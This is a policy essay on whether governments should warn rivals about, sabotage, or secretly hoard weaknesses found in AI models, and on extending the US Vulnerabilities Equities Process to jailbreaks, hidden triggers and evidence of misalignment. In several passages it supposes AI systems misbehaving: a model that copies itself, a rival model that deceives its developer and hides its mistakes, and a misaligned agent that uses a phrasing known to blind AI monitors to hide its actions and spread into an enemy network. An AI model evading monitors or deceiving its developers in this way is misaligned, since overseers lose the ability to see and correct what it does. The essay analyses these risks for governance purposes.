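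The US government privately warned Iran of a terrorist threat before two suicide bombers killed about 95 people in the Iranian city of Kerman on 3 January 2024, according to Reuters' *US warned Iran of ‘terrorist threat’ before Jan. 3 attack* (2024). The bombers struck a ceremony for a general whom the United States had killed in 2020, and the Islamic State claimed responsibility. Reuters also reported that analysts thought the warning might be an attempt to build trust. Iran International's *Iran Ignored US Warnings Of Impending ISIS Attack* (2024) put the warning more than a week before the bombing.

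The Iran Times (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the warning was specific enough about the location to be useful. It also said Iran might have tried to use the information, in which case somebody believed the warning but it still failed. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update* (2024) recorded that Iran publicly denied receiving any warning from the United States.

Two months later, American officials warned Russia about an attack on a concert hall near Moscow. The local CIA station privately told Russian officials that the plot involved ISIS-K, an offshoot of the Islamic State, according to *Why Russia’s Vast Security Services Fell Short on Deadly Attack* (2024). The next day, on 7 March, the US embassy publicly advised Americans to avoid concerts and other large gatherings for 48 hours. On 19 March President Putin dismissed such warnings as "outright blackmail".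 On 22 March gunmen attacked the hall, Crocus City Hall, and killed 144 people.

The two governments disagree about how useful the warning was. American officials said it named Crocus City Hall but suggested an attack within days, according to *U.S. Intelligence Warning to Moscow Named Specific Target of Attack*. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) reported that Russia's state news agency said the information was general. Each government had an interest in its own version. The wrong date may also have mattered, because guards may relax after two uneventful weeks.

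After the Crocus City Hall attack, some people treated the US warning as evidence of American guilt. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Crocus City Hall Concert Attack* (2024) argued that the Kremlin saw the warning as "proof" of US involvement. The claim that the United States had ordered the attack spread widely enough that Asiedu and Jacobson published a rebuttal, *US warning Russia about a terror attack* (2024). A warning about AI could raise the same suspicion, particularly if the sender was known to attack its rival's computers.

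Newsday (2024) recounts that Venezuela's government was "suspicious and incredulous" in 2004 when American officials warned it of a plot to kill President Hugo Chávez. But warnings can fail for reasons other than distrust. In 2011 Russia told the United States that Tamerlan Tsarnaev, a US resident, had extremist ties. American officials decided that he was not a domestic threat, and in 2013 he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon. Newsday reports that a US government review later faulted the officials' follow-up.

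A few cases are not enough to estimate b reliably, and failures are more visible than successes because a prevented attack may never make the news. The American decisions are more informative, because the United States warned two hostile governments even though most of the likely victims were foreigners. It either put some value on foreign lives or thought the warnings would do it very little harm.

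A warning about misalignment could be harder to act on than one about terrorism. Russia could easily have put more police outside a concert hall, whereas a Chinese company might have to shut down its best model. But the company could check the claim itself. If the Americans sent the prompts that made the model copy itself, the company's engineers could repeat the test without trusting the sender or learning an informant's name. This works best for open-weight models, because the Americans could have tested the model without spying.

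### Is there a channel for such a warning?

After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue about AI and a separate communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe the channel in nearly the same words. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other.

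Bessent gave more details in early October, when he told Axios that the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents, a subject close to misalignment, and that he planned to propose a notification process. In November he said the two sides also expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

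EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that it is still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It also described Bessent's idea as letting either side warn the other about incidents involving "its models", which suggests that China would report a problem with a Chinese model, not that the United States would tell China about one. A worrying test result might not count as an incident if the model had not done any harm.

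Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement could limit the damage from a misaligned military system, but it would not help either side discover one. There is no public sign that the incident channel has started working.

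A channel also needs people at both ends who can judge a technical claim. When American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings criticised the mismatch. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that leaders will create only "a channel rather than a process" unless their agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and act on the results.

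Bucknall and colleagues examined which kinds of safety research rivals could share. They considered whether cooperation would advance dangerous abilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or let the rival do harm, for example by planting a backdoor. They judged it safer to cooperate on shared protocols and verification methods than on shared infrastructure or model evaluations.

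A warning about a rival's model is the result of an evaluation, so it belongs to one of the harder areas for cooperation. But before either country has anything to report, the two could agree on a protocol that defines an incident, sets a threshold for reporting, and specifies what information to send and to whom. Verification research could also help, because a verifiable audit would let the recipient confirm that the sender had reported its results accurately. If the two countries built the verification tools together, one side might plant a flaw that let it fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

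The United States could also share a method instead of a finding. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. The United States might be able to share a good test for misalignment in the same way. China could use the test on its own models without telling anyone the results, and the United States would not have to accuse a particular company. Sharing the test would be a poor choice if it also showed how to make models more capable or how to evade American audits.

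### Would states threaten sabotage instead?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to disable rival AI projects that threaten them. They argue that a rival's very powerful AI endangers a state's survival whether the rival loses control of the AI or keeps it. If every major power knows that others will sabotage such a project, each may decide not to attempt one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

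*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 paper, describes how the sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supplies. States have sabotaged dangerous projects before, as when the United States and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme with malware. The threat of sabotage can keep the peace only if each side can see what the other is building and can sabotage it.

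A threat could make a warning more effective, because a government that ignored the evidence might still want to avoid an attack. But the threat would also give that government a reason to doubt the evidence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument implies that the United States would want to stop a sufficiently powerful Chinese project even if the AI was perfectly under control. China therefore could not tell whether the Americans believed their claim of misalignment or were using it as an excuse.

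Planning for sabotage would also discourage disclosure of ordinary flaws. An agency that might have to disable a Chinese project would want to keep every way into the project's computers secret, including flaws that also exist in American companies' systems.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers secure their projects against hacking and other covert sabotage, states could threaten those projects only with missiles, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable. Better security would also make it harder to see what a rival was building, so each side might act on weaker evidence.

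Mistakes would do much more harm if a government sabotaged suspect models than if it warned their developers. In the first part of the sandbagging experiment, three of the four models the auditors flagged were harmless. If a government had warned the developers of all four, it would have lost some credibility and wasted some engineers' time. If it had sabotaged all four, it would have attacked three harmless models.

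## Would war lead governments to hoard findings about rival models?

War would probably lead governments to keep more findings about rival AI models secret, especially about models that only the enemy uses. They would have less reason to hide weaknesses that their own models share, because war makes those weaknesses more dangerous to leave unfixed. There is no public record of a government at war finding a weakness in an enemy's trained model and deciding what to do with it, so the question remains open.

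The claim is that a state at war will classify a robustness or interpretability finding about an enemy's model and keep it for use. A government that published only a score, as CAISI did for DeepSeek, would still be hoarding if it kept the working attack to itself.

### Why war favours secrecy

A way to hide missile launchers from a rival's model may never be needed in peacetime, but in war it could save launchers the week it is found. War also removes a common reason to disclose a flaw, which is to let the model's developer fix it. The equities board asks whether the developer is likely to do so, but if the developer works for the enemy's defence ministry, the board would not want the flaw fixed.

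Officials may classify the finding without much thought. If a spy stole the model, publishing its weaknesses could expose the spy. Many of the government's testers already work in secret under Executive Order 14409, though FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a project to add independent assessment.

Outsiders can't easily object to a decision they never hear about. Congress receives annual totals for software flaws, but no law appears to require even that for weaknesses in AI models. CSET's *Securing AI* asks whether governments that know of such weaknesses are obliged to disclose them, and notes that decades of debate about software have produced guidelines for similar decisions.

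### Why hoarding can backfire

A weakness in an enemy's model may also affect allied governments and domestic companies, because jailbreaks often transfer between models and both sides may run the same open-weight model. If the government keeps the weakness secret, these allies and companies stay exposed to an enemy that has a stronger motive in wartime to look for it and fewer reasons not to use it.

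Independent researchers may also publish the weakness first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a jailbreak that made even GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best-defended models, help with cyberattacks. A government might persuade domestic researchers to stay silent, but it has little influence over researchers abroad. The chance of independent publication matters mainly for models that the public can use.

### A rule for keeping a finding

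A simple rule shows how these considerations combine. A state should keep a finding for another year if:

V > s × r × f × L

V is the value of using the weakness that year, s is the chance that the state's own models share it, and r is the chance that the enemy finds it. L is the loss if the enemy then attacks, and f is the share of that loss that disclosure would prevent. V and L must be in the same units.

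Suppose an American agency learns how to hijack agents built on a Chinese open-weight model. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | V | s | r | f | L | s × r × f × L | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 10 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 200 | 24 | Disclose |
| War makes the attack more valuable | 30 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 200 | 24 | Keep |
| War also doubles the enemy's chance of finding it | 30 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 200 | 48 | Disclose |
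| The same, but American models probably don't share it | 30 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 200 | 6 | Keep |
| American models share it, but disclosure prevents little | 30 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 200 | 9.6 | Keep |

War can therefore push the decision either way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI has sped up the search for software flaws. If AI does the same for model weaknesses, the enemy's chance of finding the weakness may rise even without a war.

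The last row is uncomfortable because it means the harder a weakness is to repair, the stronger the case for hiding it. But users who knew about the weakness could still limit the agent's access, which would raise f.

V should include only the value that disclosure would destroy. If the agency warned American developers privately and the enemy never learned of the warning, the agency could keep using the attack. But if the warning leaked to an enemy that had not yet found the weakness, disclosure could do more harm than good.

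### Why an agency may keep too much

An agency can see V in its own work, such as the number of messages it has read or launchers it has hidden. L is much harder to see because the loss would fall on companies, hospitals and allies, and may never happen.

In the third row of the table, the state should disclose the weakness. But if the agency thought L was 100 instead of 200, it would calculate 24 instead of 48 and keep the weakness secret. To estimate L accurately, it would have to ask companies which models they use and what those models can access, and these questions might reveal the weakness. Even an agency that knew the true figure might give that figure little weight if its superiors judged the agency only on its operations.

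The agency also cannot easily see r, since an enemy that has found the weakness will try to hide that.

Some states may hoard even without such mistakes. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?*, by Friedman, Moore and Procaccia, presents two mathematical models of countries that find software flaws. In one model the countries only stockpile flaws, and in the other they can also attack. In both, at least one country has an incentive to prepare for attack instead of securing its own systems. This result does not show that every country at war will hoard.

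### China's flaw-reporting law

In peacetime, China gave its government early access to software flaws. Since 1 September 2021, hardware and software makers have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them.

The rule also generally bars researchers from publishing a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, and requires police approval to publish one during "major national events", according to *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021). Researchers cannot share information about an undisclosed flaw with anyone abroad except the product's maker. If the rule covers AI models, which is unclear, a Chinese researcher could report a jailbreak to OpenAI but not to CAISI or UK AISI.

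Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found in *Sleight of hand* that the ministry must pass the reports to China's national cyber emergency centre. The centre's partners include a contractor for the Chinese military and an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. Spies can therefore learn of a flaw before its maker has patched it.

A separate scheme requires 151 security companies to report flaws directly to the spy agency. Cary and Del Rosso calculated from its membership rules that the companies must report at least 1,955 a year, including at least 141 critical ones. The number they actually report is unknown.

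The public now learns about fewer flaws. The emergency centre's database listed a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. This may be partly because the centre now waits for a patch before publishing. But Cary and Del Rosso suspect that makers are not hearing about some flaws at all, because if they were, they would have issued patches and the centre would have published the flaws. At least one foreign company that obeyed the rule said it received no reports about its own products in return, and fewer reports from China than before.

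It is harder to establish whether China is stockpiling these flaws. Cary and Del Rosso cite Microsoft, which judged in 2022 that the rule had "likely" contributed to Chinese hackers using more zero-days. But later counts fell. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* attributes 12 zero-day attacks to China in 2023, five in 2024 and ten of the 104 identified worldwide by late 2025. The security company infers that China is saving its best flaws for a crisis. It also admits that outsiders may be missing some attacks, and that Chinese hackers can often get in through old, unpatched flaws.

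Some evidence from before the rule is more direct. In 2017, Recorded Future's *China’s Ministry of State Security Likely Influences National Network Vulnerability Publications* described a serious flaw in Microsoft Office that the spy agency's database listed 57 days after the American one did. A Chinese hacking group was exploiting the flaw during the delay.

Russia may follow China's example. Cimpanu (2025), in *Russian bill would require researchers to report bugs to the FSB*, reported that Russian lawmakers were still discussing a similar duty to report flaws to the country's security service in October 2025. Russia was already at war in Ukraine, so its bill fits the hoarding claim a little better than China's example does.

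### What American officials have said about attacking

The US government has become more open about its offensive hacking abilities, which earlier administrations mostly kept quiet about. The White House (2026) promised in its March cyber strategy to "deploy the full suite of U.S. government defensive and offensive cyber operations". CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* quotes a passage that credits American cyber operators with supporting the attack on Iran's nuclear sites and the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

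Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, presented the strategy later that month, while the United States was fighting Iran. He said it was meant to change how adversaries judge the risk of attacking American infrastructure (GovCIO Media, *U.S. Cyber Strategy Aims to Reset Adversaries’ Risk Calculus Amid Iran Threats*, 2026). He also said the administration wanted companies to tell the government about the threats they faced, not to carry out attacks themselves (CyberScoop, *Trump administration isn’t pushing companies to conduct cyber offense*).

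More offensive operations would make secret flaws more valuable, but these statements don't show what agencies do when they find one. Less than three months after Cairncross spoke, President Trump ordered the creation of Gold Eagle to get flaws fixed, so the administration was expanding its repair efforts along with its attacks.

### What Ukraine did with a flaw in Outlook

In one well-documented case from the war in Ukraine, the country's cyber emergency team discovered that Russian hackers were exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's Outlook email program and reported it to the company. The flaw let attackers steal login credentials by sending a message, even if the recipient did nothing. *APT28 cyberattacks using the CVE-2023-23397 vulnerability*, from Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council, attributes the attacks to APT28, a group tied to Russian military intelligence.

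Microsoft (2023) issued a patch that March and said the hackers had attacked a limited number of government, transport, energy and military organisations in Europe. The security company Akamai then found a related flaw that could get around the patch, and Microsoft fixed that flaw in May.

Disclosure was an easy choice for Ukraine because the enemy already had the flaw, Ukrainian organisations were among the targets, and a friendly company could fix it. In the rule's terms, s and r were both 1 and f was high. The case shows that a government at war will sometimes disclose a flaw, but it isn't evidence of what a government would do with a flaw the enemy hadn't found.

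Russia's behaviour fits the hoarding claim better. Its hackers had probably been exploiting the flaw for at least a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Mandiant*. John Hultquist, a threat analyst at Google, expected other governments and criminals to start exploiting it soon after it became public, so disclosure also put anyone slow to patch at risk.

### What hoarding would do to safety research at home

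A finding about an enemy's model can also help researchers make their own country's models safer. Suppose government researchers discover the internal activity that makes a Chinese AI agent treat text on a web page as an order from its user. An American developer could look for the same activity in its own agent and train it to resist such text. If the finding is secret, only people with security clearances can use it. Other researchers can't check it, and some will rediscover it, which could be expensive because finding attacks took most of the computing in the KataGo experiments.

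The government could brief a few cleared employees at each major developer. That might protect hosted models, but it would do much less for open-weight ones, because their users would also need to know about the weakness. The enemy might also notice that American models had suddenly become resistant to one kind of attack. An agency that wanted to keep using that attack would therefore have a reason to oppose even a quiet repair.

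Hoarding could also draw researchers away from defence. If the government pays well for attacks on enemy models and classifies the results, some specialists who might have published defences will work on secret attacks instead. Nobody appears to have measured this effect for AI. China published fewer industrial flaws under a rule that sent findings to the state first, which suggests how much the public can lose, though that rule also covered companies and researchers outside government.

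### When both sides keep the same secret

In the Second World War, Britain and Germany each discovered that strips of metal foil dropped from aircraft would fill a radar screen with false echoes. Each side held back because its own radar had the same weakness and the enemy could copy the trick after seeing it once. Britain first used the foil over Hamburg in July 1943, when Germany had far fewer bombers to send in return.

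Two countries at war could get into the same position with AI models. Suppose both have found the same weakness, and each believes the other has a 0.3 chance of finding it. Using the figures in the second row of the table, each calculates a right-hand side of 24, which is less than the V of 30, and keeps the weakness secret. But both have already found it, so r is 1 and the right-hand side is 80. Both would do better to have the weakness repaired, but neither knows this.

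*ExTRUST* (2023) proposes a way for rival states to reduce their stockpiles of software exploits. If two states could discover which flaws they both held without revealing the rest, they could agree to disclose the shared ones. This would be harder for model weaknesses, because the two states might describe the same weakness differently. They would also have to cooperate during a war.

### Could a misaligned AI exploit the weakness?

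War might lead governments to hoard findings about rival models, but nobody has observed this. Suppose two warring governments both use AI monitors to check what their AI agents do, and both know a phrasing that makes the monitors overlook harmful actions. Each might keep the phrasing secret to use against the other and leave its own monitors unfixed.

A misaligned agent on one side's network might discover the same words by trial and error, or read them in the files of the team that keeps them. It could then hide its actions on that network and, because the enemy's monitors have the same weakness, enter the enemy's network undetected. Each government would know that the other had a motive to attack, so each might blame the other and retaliate while the agent continued to spread. Governments at war would find it especially hard to believe a warning that a misaligned AI was responsible.

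For this to happen, the agent would have to be misaligned and also capable enough to find the weakness and use it unnoticed. An agent that capable could probably find other weaknesses too, so repairing this one might only delay it. But it would be strange to leave open a weakness that both governments already understood, since it would be among the easiest to close.

The possibility also changes the retention rule, because r has so far covered only discovery by the enemy, and a misaligned agent, a criminal group or a third country could also find the weakness. In the second row of the table, raising r from 0.3 to 0.4 to allow for them would raise the right-hand side from 24 to 32. This exceeds the wartime V of 30, so the state should disclose.

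## Could the US process be adapted to AI models?

With small changes to its charter, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) could handle some weaknesses in AI models, such as a specific jailbreak or a hidden trigger. It is much less suited to research on how models work or to evidence of misalignment. Nobody appears to have published a detailed equities process for model weaknesses, and the 2026 calls to update the VEP mostly concern ordinary software flaws found by AI.

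### Five cases

Suppose US government researchers make five discoveries:

- a painted pattern that makes an enemy drone's recognition model miss armoured vehicles
- a jailbreak of an American company's hosted model
- a hidden trigger in a Chinese open-weight model that American firms have built into their products
- the internal activity that produces refusals in several chatbots
- logs suggesting that a rival's model deceives its own developer

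This is how the charter's wording would apply to each.

| Discovery | A "vulnerability"? | Already "publicly known"? | Excluded as misuse of features? | Who is the vendor? | Can the vendor patch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern that blinds a drone | Yes | No, only the general problem | No | The enemy's defence ministry or its contractor | Partly |
| Jailbreak | Probably | No, only the general problem | Arguably | The American developer | Usually, but similar jailbreaks may still work |
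| Hidden trigger | Yes | Yes, if the developer planted it | No | The Chinese developer, and firms that adapted the model | Not in copies already downloaded |
| Source of refusals | Not by itself | Perhaps not the details | Probably, for open-weight models | Every developer whose model works this way | There is no specific flaw to patch |
| Deception of the developer | Only if someone could exploit it | No, only the general problem | No | The rival developer | Uncertain |

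The U.S. government's charter covers flaws in "information systems and technologies", which is broad enough to include flaws in a drone's recognition model. Whether it covers jailbreaks is less certain. The CVE list counts only weaknesses that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a chatbot that writes forbidden instructions may harm none of these. Musser and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a vulnerability lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". A developer's ban on helping with cyberattacks is such a policy, so a jailbreak that gets around it would count. But they point out how hard it is to tell an attack from ordinary behaviour, such as wearing sunglasses in front of a facial recognition camera.

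### When is a model weakness "publicly known"?

The VEP does not cover flaws that the product's maker already knows about. Every AI developer knows that jailbreaks exist and that altered images can fool recognition models. If this general knowledge were enough to exclude a flaw, the board would never review either kind.

A jailbreak should not count as known just because its general type is known, since nobody applies that standard to software. Programmers had known for decades that a missing length check could expose a computer's memory, but Heartbleed remained unknown until somebody found that particular missing check. The board should likewise ask whether the developer knows about the specific jailbreak under review, or at least about one that the same repair would stop.

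The hidden trigger reveals a gap in the charter. If the Chinese developer planted it, the charter would treat it as publicly known because its maker knows about it, even if no American user did. The board might then be unable to review the trigger, even though the US government did not create it. The board could review the same trigger if an outsider had planted it by poisoning the training data, but the researchers might have no way to tell which had happened. An amendment could close the gap by excluding the maker's knowledge when the maker may be responsible for the flaw.

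### Is a jailbreak just misuse?

The charter also excludes cases where someone misuses a device's available features to make it work in a non-standard way. An agency that wanted to avoid a review could argue that a jailbreak fits this description, since the user only enters text, which the model is designed to accept.

But an attacker who uses SQL injection also types text into a form meant for text, and security specialists treat that as a software flaw. The developer trained the chatbot to refuse, and the jailbreak defeats that protection. The exclusion applies better to someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded open-weight model, because the developer chose to let people change it.

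### Who would the board tell?

The charter assumes that a maker who learns of a flaw will probably patch it. CSET argued in 2022 that policies for machine learning should put less weight on patches and more on other ways to reduce the danger. It described a competition to make image-recognition models harder to fool, in which the winning entry's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 79 to 62 percent and altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. A defence can also create a new problem, since one that stops attackers from hiding a tank may make it easier for them to trick the model into detecting tanks that aren't there.

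The drone's vendor is the enemy, so the board could keep the pattern secret unless an American or allied model had the same weakness.

The jailbreak has an obvious vendor, and the US government has little reason to keep it. But the board would need to consider pulling the model, an option the charter does not list. The government used its export-control authority to do this to Claude Fable 5, in what *Policy Pulse* called the first government recall of a deployed frontier cyber model. A rule for AI should specify whether the developer gets the technical details and a chance to fix the problem before the government pulls a model.

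### What have others proposed?

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) asked whether AI researchers needed a norm for disclosing "AI 0-days". It listed questions for further research, including whom to notify, how much notice to give before publication, and what would count as a patch, but it proposed no rules. It also asked whether people should presume that every AI system is vulnerable until proven secure, which might make private disclosure unnecessary.

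CSET advises telling users as well as the developer about a weakness. In July 2022, CSET and Stanford held a workshop, later summarised by Musser and colleagues, whose participants recommended trying to extend existing security procedures to AI. They saw no need yet to amend the laws against hacking. None of their recommendations covers a government that wants to use the weakness itself.

*America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) comes closer to a policy on what the government should disclose. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it says federal agencies should give priority to sharing information about AI vulnerabilities with companies. It also recommends that the Department of Homeland Security issue guidance on fixing them and set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure can exchange warnings about AI security. Cybersecurity Dive later reported that there was no timeline for creating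 the centre. The plan does not set up a procedure for deciding when an agency may keep a weakness secret.

Two proposals from 2026 would improve the public records. A package of AI bills introduced in the House of Representatives would direct NIST to add AI systems to the National Vulnerability Database and work with CISA to create a federal reporting process, as *Policy Pulse* reported in May. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues that the CVE system does not cover poisoning and adversarial examples, and that a way to share them is needed. Both proposals would help people who want to report a weakness, but a public database does not oblige intelligence agencies to report the weaknesses they know about.

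These proposals all concern flaws in AI models, whereas the 2026 calls to change the VEP concern software flaws that models find. Healey and Daniel want a process that can cope with a flood of them. Rapid7, a security company, also asks for updates to the VEP in *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026), but its announcement does not specify them. Schneier's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, who sees growing tension between the offensive and defensive uses of flaws and calls for faster, coordinated patching. A faster board would also help with model weaknesses, but it would still have to decide what counts as a weakness and whom to tell.

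### Should agencies have to disclose weaknesses their own side shares?

The charter's presumption of disclosure makes little sense for a pattern that fools only an enemy's drone. A narrower rule would presume disclosure only when the weakness also affects models that Americans or their allies use. Before an agency could ask to keep an attack secret, it would have to test it on those models with their usual filters in place.

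This rule might cover almost every weakness, because many attacks work at least occasionally on other models. An agency would want a threshold, such as counting a weakness as shared only if the attack succeeds at least half the time. But an attack that rarely succeeds can still be dangerous if it can be repeated. Suppose a hidden instruction hijacks an American email agent in 3 percent of attempts. If an attacker sends 100 such emails and the results are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 percent. The threshold should be much lower for attacks that are easy to repeat than for a disguise that has to work the first time.

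### Should secrecy expire?

After WannaCry, Schneier proposed that agencies keep a software flaw secret for no more than six months, with one extension. The same limit could apply to model weaknesses. An agency would lose little under this limit if the model changes often, since Musser and colleagues note that weaknesses may be very short-lived when an organisation keeps retraining its model on new data.

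A fixed deadline for disclosure would be hardest to defend for a weakness that lasts. If a method hijacks agents built on an old open-weight model, publishing it on schedule would give criminals a working attack on copies that nobody can update. During a war, the deadline might also expose a disguise that soldiers still relied on.

Permission to keep the weakness secret could instead expire at the deadline unless the board voted to renew it. A tied vote would then lead to disclosure. The board could also meet its obligation by warning users that the old model is unsafe, without publishing the method.

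### Should CAISI have a seat?

The board's current members may not know whether an attack transfers to other models or whether a developer could stop it. CAISI's staff, who test models, could tell them. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which already has a seat on the board, so it could advise the department's representative without any change to the charter.

But developers might stop giving CAISI their unreleased models if the people who tested them could later vote to keep secret the weaknesses they found.

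One solution is to keep those findings away from the board. Government testers who discover a weakness using access that a developer gave them would have to report it to that developer. CAISI could still advise the board on weaknesses that agencies found in other ways, such as by studying a Chinese model. The rule would have to bind every official who joins a test, including those from the NSA. Otherwise, an agency could get around it by sending its own staff.

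### Who would check the decisions?

Gaudion's proposal for the intelligence agencies' Inspector General to audit retained software flaws could extend to AI. An auditor could examine how often the board retained weaknesses that American models also had, and whether agencies had run the tests they described.

AI weaknesses would be harder to audit, because an agency can keep one out of the records by deciding that it isn't a weakness. It could file a jailbreak as ordinary misuse, or an attack on a drone as camouflage research. It could also record 50 versions of one attack as a single weakness, or count them separately and disclose 49 to improve its figures. The auditor would need access to the agency's research on models as well as the cases it had submitted, so more people would know about the attacks.

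### Can a government share the defence but not the attack?

The charter already lets the board share a way to reduce the danger without explaining the flaw. For AI, this could mean giving American developers a filter that blocks a hijacking method while an agency keeps using the method against a rival. Brundage, Avin and colleagues observed that researchers can choose how much to publish, from a rough idea to a trained model with instructions.

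However, the filter may reveal the attack. Anyone who can use the filter can send it thousands of messages and see which ones it blocks. Users of open-weight models would need their own copies of the filter, so the rival could obtain one too.

Users may also need the attack itself to find out whether they are vulnerable. CSET noted that companies often adapt a model to their own purposes, so two products built on the same model may not have the same weaknesses. A company can tell whether a Windows flaw affects it by checking which version it runs, but it may have to try an attack on its adapted model. CSET thought releasing working attacks was fairly safe because they were unreliable outside the laboratory. That view was reasonable in 2022, but it is weaker now that simple techniques can produce jailbreaks that work on most harmful requests.

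### Should evidence of misalignment go to somebody else?

The board's questions assume that an attacker exploits a flaw and a maker repairs it. Both assumptions may be wrong if a rival's model is deceiving its developer. A separate group could judge how strong the evidence is, whether the danger could spread, and whether to warn the rival through the new US–China channel. It would need people who can audit models and diplomats who know how the other government is likely to react.

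But one finding can belong to both groups. Suppose an agency learns that a Chinese model hides its mistakes from its developer whenever a report contains certain words. This is evidence of misalignment, but spies could also use the words to hide their own activity. If the agency could choose where to send the finding, it would choose the group more likely to keep it secret. The agency should have to send the finding to both, and neither should be able to stop the other from considering it.

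### Would it be better to have no process?

According to CSET, the British government does not disclose flaws in software that is "vulnerable-by-design", because fixing one flaw does not make such software secure. Some people might similarly conclude that weaknesses in AI models are too common to be worth reviewing, and a government could then keep almost any of them secret. CSET warned that this would leave users unaware of the risks they were taking.

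The argument is reasonable for individual jailbreaks. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal ones in one round of tests, and a board that meets monthly could not debate each one. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, so government testers could send jailbreaks to the developer without involving the board.

Some model weaknesses last, such as KataGo's trouble with rings or a trigger in an open-weight model. Some people might still say that most don't last long enough to stockpile. Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that something similar may be happening to software exploits. But an agency gives up little by disclosing a weakness that will soon disappear anyway.

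Brundage, Avin and colleagues expected governments to be most likely to weaponize the attacks that are hardest to defend against. An agency would also most want to keep these attacks without a review. A small process could concentrate on them by covering hidden triggers, methods that can generate new attacks, and reliable ways to take over an AI agent. The board would probably see few enough of these to consider each one properly.
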